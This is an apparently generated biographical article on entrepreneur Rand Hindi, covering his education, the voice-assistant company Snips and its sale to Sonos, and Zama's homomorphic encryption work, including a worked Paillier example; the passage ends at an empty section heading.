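# Rand Hindi: a career from bioinformatics to Snips and Zama

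## Education, first projects, awards and public appointments

Rand Hindi is a French-Lebanese entrepreneur who moved to France as a child and built websites as a teenager in the late 1990s. He earned a degree in computer science and a doctorate in bioinformatics (the use of computing to study biological data) at University College London. In 2013 he co-founded Snips in Paris, which first predicted crowding on trains and later made voice assistants. Sonos, the American speaker company, bought Snips in 2019. While running Snips, he sat on the French Digital Council, which advises the government, and in early 2017 he co-led an official working group on AI and jobs. In 2020 he started Zama with the cryptographer Pascal Paillier. Zama develops encryption that lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, and in 2026 the company auctioned its own token.

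Most of this work depends on machine learning, in which programmers give software many examples instead of writing out rules, and the software adjusts itself until it handles new cases well. The computation can run in the cloud or on the user's device. With cloud processing, the device sends its data to a company's server. The user then has to trust that nobody hacks the server, no government gets access to it and no rogue employee looks through the database, as Hindi explained in Console's *Homomorphic encryption with Rand Hindi* (2022). With on-device processing, the program runs on the user's own phone or speaker, so the data can stay there.

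A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. On public networks anyone can read it. Hindi said in Bankless' *The Holy Grail of Crypto Privacy* (2025) that this is because people can only check the record by recomputing it, which requires seeing the data. A token is a tradable digital unit on a blockchain. Companies often use tokens to charge for a service or raise money.

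### Early ventures and the privacy story

Nearly everything known about Hindi's teenage years comes from Hindi himself. The usual account is a short biography that appears in almost the same words in Team Digitale's *Rand Hindi*, a 2017 page from an Italian government office, and NEXT Conference's *Rand Hindi*, an undated speaker page. According to this biography, he was coding at 10, founded a social network at 14 and a web agency at 15, took up machine learning at 18 and started a doctorate at 21. The ages fit the dates he gives elsewhere. But neither page names the network or the agency, or gives any figure for users or customers, so outsiders can check little of the account.

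Hindi traces his interest in privacy to the social network. He begins *People should not care about privacy*, an essay on Zama's blog, by admitting to a crime. In 1999, he writes, he helped a friend build a site with profile pages, photo albums and private messages. A couple of years later, someone at school began to bully him. Hindi could get into the site's database, so he read the bully's private messages until he found something embarrassing, then used it to blackmail the bully into stopping. He writes that reading other people's messages made him feel sick, and he vowed to protect privacy online.

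A listing on Plushcap (2021) dates the essay to August 2021, some twenty years after the events, and the story leads into a case for the encryption that Zama develops. The story hardly flatters Hindi, which counts in its favour. He gives a milder version in a recent podcast interview, Around The Coin's *The Future of Hardware and Software Integration*, where he mentions no bully or blackmail and says it felt wrong that he could see everybody's data because he had built the website. He adds that working with DNA during his doctorate strengthened the conviction, and that from then on anything he built "had to have some level of privacy built into it".

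The two profiles closest to his early career don't mention privacy. The MIT Technology Review award citation on Innovators Under 35 treats smartphones that "follow us everywhere, and record all we do" as a promising source of data. In September 2014 Hindi told a reporter for Wamda's *How French-Lebanese entrepreneur Rand Hindi made it onto MIT's 35 Under 35* that a planned Snips app "tracks a whole lot of data" about its user. The school story may still be true, since a reporter may leave things out and a teenager's vow may take years to shape a business. But the profiles suggest that privacy became the public theme of his career later than he now implies, probably around 2015, when he says he was researching confidentiality for AI.

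### Studies at UCL

Hindi's first degree was a BSc in computer science. According to Innovators Under 35, he became interested in machine learning at UCL and used it to predict from HIV's genes whether the virus would resist particular drugs. He then earned a doctorate in bioinformatics.

HIV copies itself quickly and makes many errors. Some of these errors change the proteins that drugs attack, which can stop a drug from working. *Quantitative Prediction of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Drug Resistance* describes how a laboratory can measure resistance directly by exposing a patient's variant of the virus to the drug. Researchers can also predict resistance from the variant's genetic sequence. They train a model on many sequences whose resistance laboratories have already measured, to find which changes at which positions go with resistance. The model can then sort new variants into resistant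 and susceptible, or estimate how strong the resistance is. Of the 98 articles in *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, a 2026 systematic review, 23 dealt with predicting resistance or finding its genetic signatures. Even fairly simple methods, such as decision trees that branch on what is at each position, predicted resistance with good accuracy.

Hindi's own contribution is unclear. The biographies give no title, year or supervisor for his thesis, and web searches turn up neither the thesis nor a paper from it, though UCL's repository may well hold a record. He described the doctorate to Console as "a PhD in AI", and on Around The Coin as AI applied to biology, with a focus on DNA. Both descriptions fit a bioinformatics thesis that used machine learning, but neither shows what question it answered or whether it included the HIV work.

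Team Digitale also credits him with "two graduate degrees", from Singularity University in Silicon Valley and THNK in Amsterdam. Singularity University is a private training organisation, not an accredited university, so "degree" overstates that qualification.

### The diet project

In 2008, while still a student, Hindi began an experiment on himself. The only detailed account is in Wamda and is based on what he told its reporter. He wanted to quit smoking without gaining weight, decided that no existing diet worked for everyone, and set out to write an algorithm that would use records of a person's daily life to find the right diet for them. To test it, he first spent two and a half years trying to gain weight, recording in a spreadsheet what he ate and when, when he went to bed, when he went to a nightclub and how he felt. He gained 35 kilograms. He then searched the records for patterns,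 cut out the foods that seemed consistently bad for him, and returned to his natural weight over the next two years.

Records like these can be useful because they concern the one person the diet is for, and they may show patterns that an average over thousands of people would hide, such as a habit of overeating after short nights. But they are weak evidence about causes. Two and a half years gives roughly 900 daily entries, and those entries aren't independent, because weight changes slowly and one heavy week affects the next. Testing many foods also produces false positives. If a test wrongly flags a harmless food one time in 20, it will flag about five out of 100 harmless foods. Hindi was also overeating on purpose throughout, so the foods he used to gain weight would look bad whatever their particular effect on his body.

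The weight loss isn't conclusive either, because he stopped trying to gain weight when he cut out the suspect foods, and stopping might have been enough. A better test would have been to remove and reintroduce each food several times, in random order, while keeping everything else the same.

In 2011 Hindi tried to turn the algorithm into a product, but the attempt failed. He guessed that people weren't ready for a diet that didn't come from a doctor, and by 2014 he thought fitness trackers would have changed this. He may be right, but the amount of data required seems a simpler explanation. If every person needs a different diet, every customer has to supply their own data, and Hindi had needed years of entries typed in by hand. Trackers would have removed some of that work, but customers would still have had to log their meals. Also, if he started in 2008, gained weight for two and a half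 years and lost it over another two, he was trying to launch the product before his own trial had finished.

### The MIT Technology Review and Forbes lists

Hindi's next venture was Snips, whose early work on cities brought him his best-known award, MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35. The award, still often called by its old name, TR35, recognizes young inventors and entrepreneurs. The magazine selects 35 people worldwide each year and has also run regional editions, which are less prestigious.

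It isn't certain which of these Hindi was on. The web address of his citation on Innovators Under 35 contains the year 2013, but the text gives no date or region. A September 2014 Wamda article put him on "this year's" list of 35 and mentioned an awards ceremony on 22 September. He may have won a regional award in 2013 and then been named to the global list in 2014, which would fit both pages. The citation favors this explanation because it describes Snips as a specialist in predictive models for cities, a business the company had dropped for a phone app by September 2014. But neither page mentions two awards, and there may have been only one, with a wrong date on one of the pages. Later biographies just call him a TR35 winner.

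The magazine praised him for finding everyday uses for large collections of data. Its main example was Tranquilien, an app that Snips developed with the French national railways to predict how full trains would be, so that passengers could spread out more evenly. It also credited him with "contextual" models, which it said look for the factors behind an event and use them to predict the next one, for instance by combining data on where crowds go with weather and spending. The magazine contrasted these with statistical models, but the distinction is doubtful, because a model that learns from past data how weather affects crowds is a statistical model with more inputs. It said his next project was to predict road accidents in San Francisco.

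The Forbes honour is less well documented. Team Digitale, NEXT Conference and Console all say that Forbes chose Hindi for a "30 under 30" list, but none gives a year or an edition. Forbes publishes several such lists for different regions and industries, and until someone finds his name on one, the only support for the claim is his biographies.

### The French Digital Council and the report on AI and jobs

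Hindi has also lectured at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for political science. He had stakes in more than 30 companies by early 2022 and in about 100 by his own more recent count, mostly young technology and longevity firms. His public appointment is much better documented than his teaching or investing.

Hindi was a member of the French Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, or CNNum) by March 2017. In Bonnet (2016), in *Transformation numérique*, the council's secretary general described it as an independent commission of 30 unpaid members, half of them women, who served three-year terms and advised the government on digital technology. CNNum's *Penser demain* (2017) listed Hindi as a member in December 2017, with AI and privacy as his subjects. The government appointed 30 new members by decree in May 2018, according to CNNum (2018), and the NEXT Conference biography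 from his Snips years calls him a former member.

His main work there was co-leading a taskforce with Lionel Janin of France Stratégie, the government's policy-planning office. Team Digitale calls it the "AI and Jobs" taskforce and says Hindi led it. Two ministers had asked for a national AI strategy, and each working group had one leader from the administration and one from the private sector. France Stratégie's *Anticipating the Economic and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes two months of expert interviews, seminars on the economy and workshops with students. The result came out on 21 March 2017.

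Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017), in *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l’intelligence artificielle*, argued that AI would change far more jobs than it destroyed, because a machine takes over particular tasks and most jobs mix tasks that it can do with tasks that it can't. They relied on a January 2017 study in which a French employment advisory council found that about half of existing jobs could change considerably, while fewer than 10% were vulnerable enough to disappear. They also argued that a person working with an algorithm does much better than the algorithm alone. Their example was a 2016 contest in detecting metastatic cancer, where the error rate was 7.5% for the AI, 3.5% for the human and 0.5% for the two together. They did not rule out a permanent fall in the number of jobs, and took no position on a universal income or a tax on robots.

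Both pieces of evidence depend on what AI could do in 2017. The group wrote that existing software could do only very specific tasks, and that systems able to handle more general ones by understanding context were several decades away. General-purpose language models arrived within a few years. The 10% figure therefore describes a much weaker technology, and one contest from 2016 can't show that adding a human will keep improving the result. The group's method has held up better than its figures. For each task, the group proposed asking whether the technology is ready, whether the task needs narrow or broad thinking, whether society would accept its automation, and whether it calls for emotional intelligence or complex manual work.

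The group made seven recommendations:

- hold a national consultation with unions, employment agencies and regions;
- overhaul lifelong training;
- plan how people and machines will share work;
- teach organisations the value of their data for training AI;
- help companies of all sizes to adopt AI;
- open up more public data;
- work out the conditions on which data should move between countries and between companies.

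No passage is marked as Hindi's own view, so the report shouldn't be quoted as his personal forecast about work. Hindi and colleagues reasoned that the leading algorithms were mostly free to use, so the advantage would go to whoever held the data and the computing power, which meant the large American and Asian platforms. They argued that France should make more use of its own data, such as health records that grow by 1.2 billion treatment forms a year. This emphasis on data is still interesting because Snips was advertising a voice assistant that was "private by design". The group acknowledged that AI needs access to personal data which the law and the public want protected, but offered no technical solution.

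## Snips: from predicting train crowding to a voice assistant sold to Sonos

Hindi founded Snips with Michael Fester and Maël Primet, two mathematicians who, like him, had doctorates. They had no product in mind. Hindi told Wamda that they wanted to solve problems with big data, work on what interested them and see what happened. They first predicted crowding for companies and cities, then built a phone app that predicted what its user needed, and finally a voice assistant that ran without the cloud.

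### Tranquilien and the work for companies

In June 2013, Snips and SNCF, the French national railway, launched Tranquilien, an app that showed which commuter trains around Paris had free seats. Three million people a day used those trains, and half of them had smartphones, Trassard (2013) reported. The app's model used data such as population density, popular destinations and the weather, according to data.europa.eu's *Tranquilien* (2016), an EU information sheet. It predicted how full a train would be up to three days ahead. Passengers could report how full their train was, and the app updated its predictions as the reports came in.

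Snips called the app "a big success" in NewCities' *Combining Big Data and Crowdsourcing to Build a Smart City* (2014) and pointed to press coverage, posters in 10,000 trains and an open-data award. That shows people had heard of the app, but not how accurate it was or whether passengers spread out more evenly. If many passengers use the app, they may also fill a train it marks as empty, making the prediction wrong.

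In the same post, Snips described a much larger plan. If enough commuters used the app, their phones could serve as "anonymous sensors". Snips would combine searches and location signals to see where people started, changed and finished their journeys, and could pass on what it learned to restaurants, bars and shops. Such data is hard to keep anonymous because a regular commute shows roughly where someone lives and works, even without a name.

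Snips also built products for a parking operator and other companies, and Hindi said the money was good. He gave the work up because large companies took too long to buy and Snips couldn't easily resell what it built for one customer to others. The founders also didn't want to do this work in the long run.

### The phone app and the turn to privacy

By September 2014, according to Hindi, the team of ten had decided to stop making money and work on something that might fail, an app he called a "pocket brain". It would follow what its user was doing and suggest the right app, such as a transport app when they usually left the office or one for finding bicycle parking when they were cycling. Hindi argued that people had too many apps to remember and wasted time typing information into them. He had a low opinion of Google Now, the obvious competitor, partly because it worked only with Google's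 own products.

Hindi wanted the consumer app in Apple's store by January 2015, but it seems to have come out only in mid-2016, judging by VentureBeat's *Snips raises $13 million for voice platform that gives gadgets an alternative* (2017). Snips raised $6.3 million in 2015, according to Global Venturing's *Snips cuts out $13m*. The app scanned data from across the apps on a phone and processed it on the device. Digital Trends reported that the company promised even its own team couldn't see the information, and that its slogan was "private by design".

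So privacy became the selling point between September 2014 and mid-2016. The earlier version may also have kept its data on the phone, but if it did, Hindi didn't mention it to Wamda. The released app still relied on a lot of personal data. VentureBeat described the strategy as a bet that people would give the app access to more data if none of it left the phone.

The app never became very popular, VentureBeat reported, and Snips moved to voice. The company gave a more flattering reason on Product Hunt's *Snips Voice Platform*, saying that after the launch an "overwhelming number" of companies had asked how to put the technology in their own products. Both reasons may be true. Snips was selling to companies again, two or three years after Hindi had given that up. This time customers could build their own assistants on a website, which avoided much of the custom work, and device makers would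 pay once instead of for every request.

Hindi expected voice to become the main way of using machines, because people wouldn't have to learn to operate a machine that understood them. He also argued that manufacturers needed an alternative to Google and Amazon, which could change their terms at any time. Investors put another $13 million into Snips in June 2017. The carmaker Renault-Nissan was an early customer.

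He also presented the design as a legal necessity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to apply from May 2018, and Schenker (2017), in *Startup Of The Week*, quoted a blog post in which Hindi called Snips's approach "the only way to comply". That overstated the law. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018), on Hindi's own team, wrote more carefully in *Snips Voice Platform* that companies must ask for explicit consent before they collect user data, and a cloud assistant can ask for that consent too.

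### How the voice assistant worked

Coucke and colleagues gave the main account of the system. Saade, Coucke and colleagues followed later in 2018 with a shorter paper, *Spoken Language Understanding on the Edge*. The same twelve people wrote both papers. They include Primet but not Hindi, so the credit for the engineering belongs to the team.

The Snips team was trying to run spoken language understanding, which turns speech into a structured command, on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with 1 GB of memory. The best speech recognisers of the time combined several neural networks, each with hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns).

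The first component, the acoustic model, uses a neural network to turn sound into probabilities for phones, the small units of sound that make up words. Every 10 milliseconds it processes a 25-millisecond slice of audio. The team trained networks of several sizes. The largest had 15.4 million parameters and couldn't keep up with live speech on the Raspberry Pi, so they chose one with 2.6 million, which took up 10 MB. In a test with a general vocabulary of 200,000 words, this smaller network led to errors in 7.6% of words on clear recordings and 19.6% on harder ones, compared with 4.8% and 11.5% for a standard reference system.

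The team made up for the weaker network by narrowing what the system had to recognise. This happens in the second component, the language model, which turns the phone probabilities into a likely sentence. A general language model has to allow for almost anything a person might say, and commercial ones could take up terabytes. Snips built a separate, small one for each assistant from example sentences. The software first replaces the changeable parts with symbols, so that "play some music by The Rolling Stones" becomes "play some music by ARTIST". It then learns which words tend to follow which in these patterns, and lets any artist on a list fill the gap. In the papers' notation,

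$$G = \mathrm{Replace}(G_p, \{G_1, \dots, G_n\})$$

where $G$ is the finished language model, $G_p$ is the model of the patterns and each $G_i$ covers the possible values of one gap, or "slot", such as artists or rooms. One result is that an obscure band on the list is about as easy to recognise as a famous one. Another is that a device can add to the lists by itself. A phone assistant could take in its owner's contacts in seconds, or a few dozen seconds for a large vocabulary, without sending the names anywhere.

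A speech recognition system with a vocabulary of only 400 words tends to mistake any other word for one of those 400. The team therefore calculated a probability for each recognised word and marked the word as unknown if the probability was too low. The system can then ignore filler words and still process the rest of the command.

The last component turns the sentence into a command. Given "set the kitchen lights intensity to 65", it should return an intent, SetLightBrightness, and two slot values, "kitchen" and "65". It first looks for an exact match with the patterns from the training sentences. If it finds none, one statistical model picks the intent and another labels the words that fill the slots. A final step converts phrases such as "tomorrow evening" into a date and time.

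Snips also had to train all this without its users' recordings. For the acoustic model, the team used hundreds to thousands of hours of speech from public and commercial sources. Most of it was clear speech recorded close to a microphone, so they simulated how it would sound in thousands of rooms of different sizes, with noise and echo.

For the commands, the team paid people on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each contributor received an intent and a slot value, for instance "switch the lights on" and "bedroom", and wrote a sentence to match. At least two out of three other contributors had to approve it. The team then repeatedly trained the system on part of the collection and had it label the rest, to find sentences with wrong or missing labels.

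The system found slot values much more accurately when it had more examples. The team scored this from 0 to 1, penalising both wrong and missed values. With 500 examples per intent instead of 10, the average score rose by 0.32, and for weather questions it doubled from 0.44 to 0.88. But paid contributors can only imagine what users will say. Someone calling across a noisy kitchen may phrase a request differently, and a company that never hears its users has few ways to find out.

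### The comparison with cloud services

According to Schenker, Snips claimed in 2017 that its software could largely outperform every major platform at understanding custom commands. The team's published results are more mixed. In June 2017 it tested Snips and competing platforms on its own collection of over 16,000 typed requests. With 70 training sentences, Snips scored 0.79 for finding slot values, and the best competitor, Facebook's Wit.ai, scored 0.73. With 2,000 training sentences, Microsoft's Luis scored 0.932 and Snips 0.930. On an outside group's benchmark, Luis came first with 0.916 and Snips second with 0.877. That comparison isn't exact, because the outside group tested Luis five months before the team tested Snips.

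Saade and colleagues then compared the whole system with Google's cloud services on spoken commands. Contributors recorded the commands close to a microphone, and the team also played the recordings through a loudspeaker two metres from a set of microphones. A command counted as correct only if the system got the intent and every slot right. The lights assistant had a vocabulary of about 400 words. The English music assistant had more than 65,000 and took up 80 MB. The team tested it with requests for artists of varying popularity on Spotify.

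| Commands understood perfectly (%) | Snips, close | Google, close | Snips, 2 metres | Google, 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 84.2 | 79.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Music in English, 1,000 most popular artists | 71.3 | 68.8 | 42.1 | 58.8 |
| Music in English, all artists tested | 68.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| Music in French, all artists tested | 75.1 | 42.3 | 55.0 | 21.9 |

The lights results support the team's claim to be on a par with the cloud. The music results need more care. The team kept their own software for interpreting the sentence and replaced only the speech recogniser with Google's. Google's recogniser was general-purpose, while the Snips one was built around music requests and lists of artists. Much of the Snips lead therefore comes from this specialisation, and a cloud service could use the same lists. People also tend to talk to a speaker from across the room, and at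 two metres Google did much better on the artists that English speakers were most likely to ask for.

These 2018 results come from tests that Snips designed and ran, although it published the data. They show that a tiny local system could compete on a narrow task. They provide little evidence about an assistant that has to answer any question, which Snips didn't try to build.

### The token sale that Snips cancelled

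In May 2018 Snips announced Snips AIR, a voice assistant for the general public, and a companion smart speaker. The assistant was due for release at the end of 2019, according to Ngo's *French Startup Snips Unveils Blockchain-Based AI Voice Assistant for Smart Homes*. Voicebot's *Snips to Enter Smart Speaker Arena and Fund the Effort* (2018) reported that Snips planned to fund the speaker through an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of newly created tokens. Users would spend the tokens on voice apps from independent developers, and a blockchain would distribute the apps and record the payments.

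Voicebot was sceptical. It noted that Snips had added an ICO to a pitch that already included voice, AI, blockchain and GDPR, and it doubted that people appreciated how hard the project was. Snips had raised about $21 million and would have to develop speech recognition in many languages, design microphones and loudspeakers, and get the product into shops. Amazon reportedly had 5,000 people working on Alexa. Some startups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars through ICOs, and Voicebot thought one might be the best way for Snips to raise that much.

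The sale was still planned in July, when Voicebot's *Rand Hindi CEO of Snips Talks Independent Voice Assistants, Privacy, Block Chain* (2018) introduced Snips as about to become the first voice AI company to hold an ICO. Snips cancelled the sale later that year, and Hindi published a post called "5 Lessons from a Failed Token Sale". The news site The Blockchain quoted two of the post's main arguments.

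Hindi argued that a token and an ICO are separate things. Snips wanted a token as a product feature, to reward developers and users for running the app store themselves. An ICO is only a way to sell tokens in advance, and Snips could instead have listed its tokens on an exchange and sold them gradually. He also argued that ICOs suited early blockchain projects because most were open-source foundations with no shares to sell, whereas Snips was an ordinary company with investors. It had raised over €22 million and was arranging another round, so it "never needed to do an ICO in the first place".

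The distinction is sound, but it doesn't explain why Snips planned the sale. It was just as true in May, when the company said an ICO would pay for the speaker. Later accounts give June 2017 as the company's last funding, so the new round apparently never closed. Hindi eventually held a token sale at Zama in 2026.

### The sale to Sonos

Sonos bought Snips for about $37.5 million in cash. The deal closed on 14 November 2019, and Sonos announced it the following week. VentureBeat reported that Snips had about 50 employees and that more than 30,000 developers had used its open-source software. Hindi said that "one of the leaders in consumer electronics" had validated the technology.

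The sale was a modest financial result. Voicebot's *Sonos Acquires Snips for $37.5 Million* cited PitchBook, a company that collects data on private firms, for a valuation of $50 million in June 2017. By that figure, Snips lost a quarter of its value in two and a half years. Sonos still paid between one and a half times and twice what investors had put in, depending on the source. Voicebot gave a total investment of $18.5 million, but the three rounds it listed add up to about $21 million. Hindi's figure was over €22 million, worth roughly $25 million in 2018.

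Sonos's chief executive, Patrick Spence, told shareholders that the company wanted the team, the patents and better voice control for music. Sonos didn't plan to compete with general-purpose assistants. This suited Snips's technology, since small specialised vocabularies work well for tasks like choosing a song. Snips's other business fitted the plan less well. Snips had named the chipmaker NXP, the bank BNP Paribas and the electrical manufacturer Legrand among its partners and customers, and Voicebot couldn't tell whether Sonos would go on supporting them. Sonos declined to answer VentureBeat's questions about the future of Snips's own hardware.

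Hobbyists lost out in the month of the purchase, when Snips announced that it would close its console, the website where people built and trained their assistants. By the spring of 2018, over 13,000 developers had used it to make more than 23,000 assistants. Home Assistant's *Sonos shutting down local voice option Snips*, a post from an open-source home-automation project, explained that users could no longer change anything in their Snips systems, not even to add a new sentence. The project also found that Snips had edited its announcement, which first said that it was closing "public access to" the console. That wording suggested that the console would stay open for internal use.

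Home Assistant called this a very bad move. It argued that people who wanted private voice control now had one fewer option, and that some of them would end up with cloud assistants. Home Assistant had an interest in the matter because it promotes local control of the home, but its complaint revealed a real limit of Snips's design. The assistants ran on the user's device, which kept the user's data safe from the company, but Snips trained them on its own servers, so users still depended on the company for every change.

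### Sonos Voice Control

The technology returned in May 2022 as Sonos Voice Control. ABI Research's *Sonos Bets on Loosening Amazon and Google’s Smart Home Voice Control Grip* (2022) described the launch version. After saying "Hey Sonos", a user could ask for a song or playlist, move the sound from one speaker to another or change the settings. The speaker did all the processing and sent neither audio nor transcripts to the cloud. The software took up more than 300 MB and worked even on voice-capable Sonos speakers from 2017.

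The first version had large gaps. It understood only English, with French due later that year. It could play music from Apple Music, Amazon Music, Deezer, Pandora and Sonos's own radio service, but not from Spotify. Sonos had said in 2019 that the Snips assistant would work alongside both Alexa and Google Assistant, but at launch it worked only alongside Alexa. ABI Research still saw a good commercial reason for the assistant. Amazon and Google sold competing speakers, so each customer who used their assistants on a Sonos device was dealing with a rival.

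According to biographies of Hindi, technology from Snips runs in more than 20 million devices. No independent count supports this. Sonos Voice Control was an optional download for any Sonos speaker with a microphone, so more speakers could run it than did. The figure might count all compatible speakers, rather than only those on which people had installed the software, let alone used it.

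## Zama and the attempt to run AI on encrypted data

Snips protected its users' data by never collecting it, so its software had to fit on the user's own device. With Zama, Hindi wanted to let people use a model on a company's server without revealing their data to the company. This requires homomorphic encryption. Zama's other founder, Pascal Paillier, published one of its best-known early versions in 1999.

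### How Hindi and Paillier founded Zama

Hindi told Around The Coin that he discovered FHE and met Paillier in 2015, while he was running Snips. He said they started Zama because Paillier came to him thinking they could make FHE work. Hindi and the startup news site Maddyness both date the founding to 2020. Other accounts give 2019, probably because Hindi sold Snips that November and sometimes talks as if one company led straight into the other. He told Console that Sonos acquired Snips in 2019 and that he had been running Zama "since then". The two men may have made plans in the last weeks of 2019, but the evidence for 2020 is stronger.

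Paillier brought the cryptography. Hindi overstated his role on Around The Coin by introducing him as one of the inventors of FHE, since Paillier's 1999 scheme only supports addition on encrypted data. Hindi was more accurate when he told Bankless that Paillier had invented one of the early homomorphic schemes and that he himself deserved no credit for the cryptography. Hindi brought a background in machine learning and experience building and selling a company. He also brought the programming language Rust, which Snips had used since 2015 and Zama chose for almost everything, according to the Rust Foundation's *Member Spotlight* (2022).

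Snips had already run into the limits of on-device processing with its speech network. Some models are too big for any phone, and a company may not want to give its model to customers. Hindi told Bankless that Snips had been thinking in tens of millions when AI turned out to need billions. FHE seemed to avoid the problem, since the model could stay on a large server and only the data would need protection. Hindi described FHE to Console as a layer of encryption on top of what developers were already doing.

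### Adding numbers without reading them

Paillier's scheme has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key, which the owner needs to decrypt. The public key is a number $n$, and the secret key is the pair of prime numbers that multiply to give it. Take $n = 35$, whose primes are 5 and 7. All the arithmetic is modulo $35^2 = 1225$, which means dividing every result by 1225 and keeping only the remainder. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random number $r$ that shares no factor with 35 and calculates

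$$c = (1 + 35m) \times r^{35} \bmod 1225$$

With $r = 2$, the random part $2^{35}$ leaves a remainder of 18. The message 4 therefore becomes $141 \times 18 = 2538$, which leaves a remainder of 88. With $r = 3$, the message 5 becomes 257. A server that has only 88 and 257 can multiply them to get 22,616, which leaves a remainder of 566.

The owner decrypts 566 by raising it to the power 12, the smallest number that both $5 - 1$ and $7 - 1$ divide. This cancels the random part and leaves 106, or $1 + 35 \times 3$. The 3 is the remainder when 12 times the message is divided by 35. Since $12 \times 9 = 108$ leaves a remainder of 3, the message is 9. This is the sum of 4 and 5, which the server computed without seeing either number or the answer.

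Multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the messages because

$$(1 + 35a)(1 + 35b) = 1 + 35(a + b) + 1225ab$$

and the last term disappears modulo 1225. The random number prevents guessing. With $r = 3$ the message 4 becomes 1062 instead of 88, so an outsider can't test a guess by encrypting it and looking for a match. Anyone can find the factors of 35, of course. Real keys have hundreds of digits.

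The server can also multiply an encrypted number by one it knows. The cube of 88 leaves a remainder of 372, which decrypts to 12, or three times 4. This is enough to compute a weighted sum, such as a credit score with known weights and encrypted answers. But the server can't multiply two encrypted numbers together or find out which is larger. A neural network needs more than weighted sums, because each unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies an activation function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without activation functions, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs.

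### Noise and bootstrapping

A fully homomorphic scheme can both add and multiply encrypted numbers. For single bits, these two operations are enough to build any circuit and so carry out any computation. Craig Gentry described the first such scheme in 2009.

Zama works with a later scheme called TFHE, which Ilaria Chillotti and three colleagues published in 2016. In simplified form, it encrypts a message $m$ as a list of random numbers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ together with

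$$b = (a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_k s_k) + \Delta m + e$$

The numbers $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the secret key, $\Delta$ is a fixed spacing between messages, and $e$ is a small random error called the noise. The owner uses the key to subtract the part in brackets, then rounds what is left to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 100, the message 4 might come out as 403, which rounds to 400 and so gives back 4. Without the noise, an attacker who knew enough of the messages could find the key by solving ordinary simultaneous equations.

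The noise grows as the server calculates. Adding 403 and 502 gives 905, which still rounds to 9, but the errors of 3 and 2 add up to 5. Multiplication usually makes the noise grow faster. Once the error passes 50, the owner rounds to the wrong answer.

The server can't decrypt the number to remove the noise that has built up. In bootstrapping, it instead runs the decryption steps on the encrypted number, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new encryption of the same number, with noise only from the bootstrapping itself.

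TFHE does the rounding with a table. The noisy value selects an entry, and the server doesn't learn which one. In ordinary bootstrapping the entry for 4 is 4, but it can instead be the value of some function $f$ at 4. The server then puts in a noisy encryption of $x$ and gets out a clean encryption of $f(x)$. Zama calls this programmable bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is the slow part of the calculation, so it helps a great deal to compute a function in the same step. If the table holds an activation function, one bootstrap removes the noise and completes the computation for that unit of the network.

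Programmable bootstrapping made operations such as finding the larger of two encrypted values more practical. Hindi told Console that "nobody could do that before" about this comparison, which is too strong, because any fully homomorphic scheme can compare two numbers bit by bit.

### Concrete and encrypted neural networks

Zama's first goal was to run AI on encrypted data. In an early statement on its website, it promised a deep learning framework that would do this with "minimal performance overhead", no changes to the network's architecture and no retraining. In 2021 Paillier and two Zama colleagues reported running networks of 20, 50 and 100 layers, without retraining, on encrypted images of handwritten digits. This supported part of the promise, though recognising digits is one of the easiest tests in machine learning.

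In early 2022, Hindi explained to Console how a developer would use Concrete, Zama's framework. The developer trains a network on unencrypted data with a standard tool such as PyTorch. They then use NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work, to rewrite the part that makes predictions, and pass it to a function that compiles it into operations on encrypted numbers. The developer can choose how much precision to give up for speed. Separate software on the user's device encrypts the input and decrypts the answer.

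By 2022, the early promise of no changes and little overhead was looking optimistic. Developers didn't need to know any cryptography, but they still had to adapt their code to its limits. Hindi advised them to use 4-bit numbers wherever 8 or 16 bits weren't necessary, because the bootstrapping table needs only 16 entries for 4-bit numbers, compared with 256 for 8-bit numbers. He also told them to avoid "if" and "else". When a condition is encrypted, the server can't determine which branch to follow, so it has to compute both and use the encrypted condition to select the result.

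One of Hindi's examples for the Rust Foundation was a face recognition service that matches a photograph against a passport while both are encrypted. The service could do the matching without learning anything about the person. Somebody still has to hold the key and read the result. If that is the company checking its customers' identities, the customers are protected from the face recognition service but not from the company.

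Speed was the main obstacle. Hindi said homomorphic encryption had been about a million times slower than ordinary computation, so one second of work took 11 days. He expected programmable bootstrapping and new chips to close the gap, and predicted that by 2025 users wouldn't notice any delay. He also said new hardware was making the technology ten times faster every couple of years. At that rate it would be only about thirty times faster by 2025, so his forecast depended on much larger gains from elsewhere.

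### The 2024 target for language models

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Zama's first goal, running AI on encrypted data, much harder. A Zama employee told TechRound that the company had mostly been targeting AI until large language models "changed the game". These models already needed enormous computing power, and encrypting the data meant they needed even more. Blockchain programs are far smaller, and Zama found that its technology was ready for them.

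Hindi didn't give up on AI, and his 2024 plan for Zama included a target of "dozens of encrypted LLM tokens per second". A token here is a piece of text, often a short word, rather than a blockchain token. Dozens per second would be faster than most people read. That year he told Maddyness that the technology was "not yet fast enough" for AI tools or the cloud. Blockchain was a way into the market, and he thought most of Zama's revenue would probably come from AI in 10 years.

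Zama has made FHE faster. Hindi told Bankless in December 2025 that it was about a thousand times faster than when the company started five years earlier, and that it was on track to improve tenfold every year. The first figure works out to about fourfold a year, so tenfold would be a sharp acceleration. Both figures are his own, and he gave them in a discussion of blockchain transactions, so they are little guide to how fast a language model would run.

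By then Zama had turned away from AI. Hindi said the company had for a time built for both AI and blockchains, and might "come back around to AI at some point". In January 2026 he told Around The Coin that Zama still had an AI product but there was "just no demand" for it.

*How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presented HEIR, Google's open-source compiler for running AI on encrypted data. Zama had set out to do much the same job with Concrete.

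### Belfort's Bel-0

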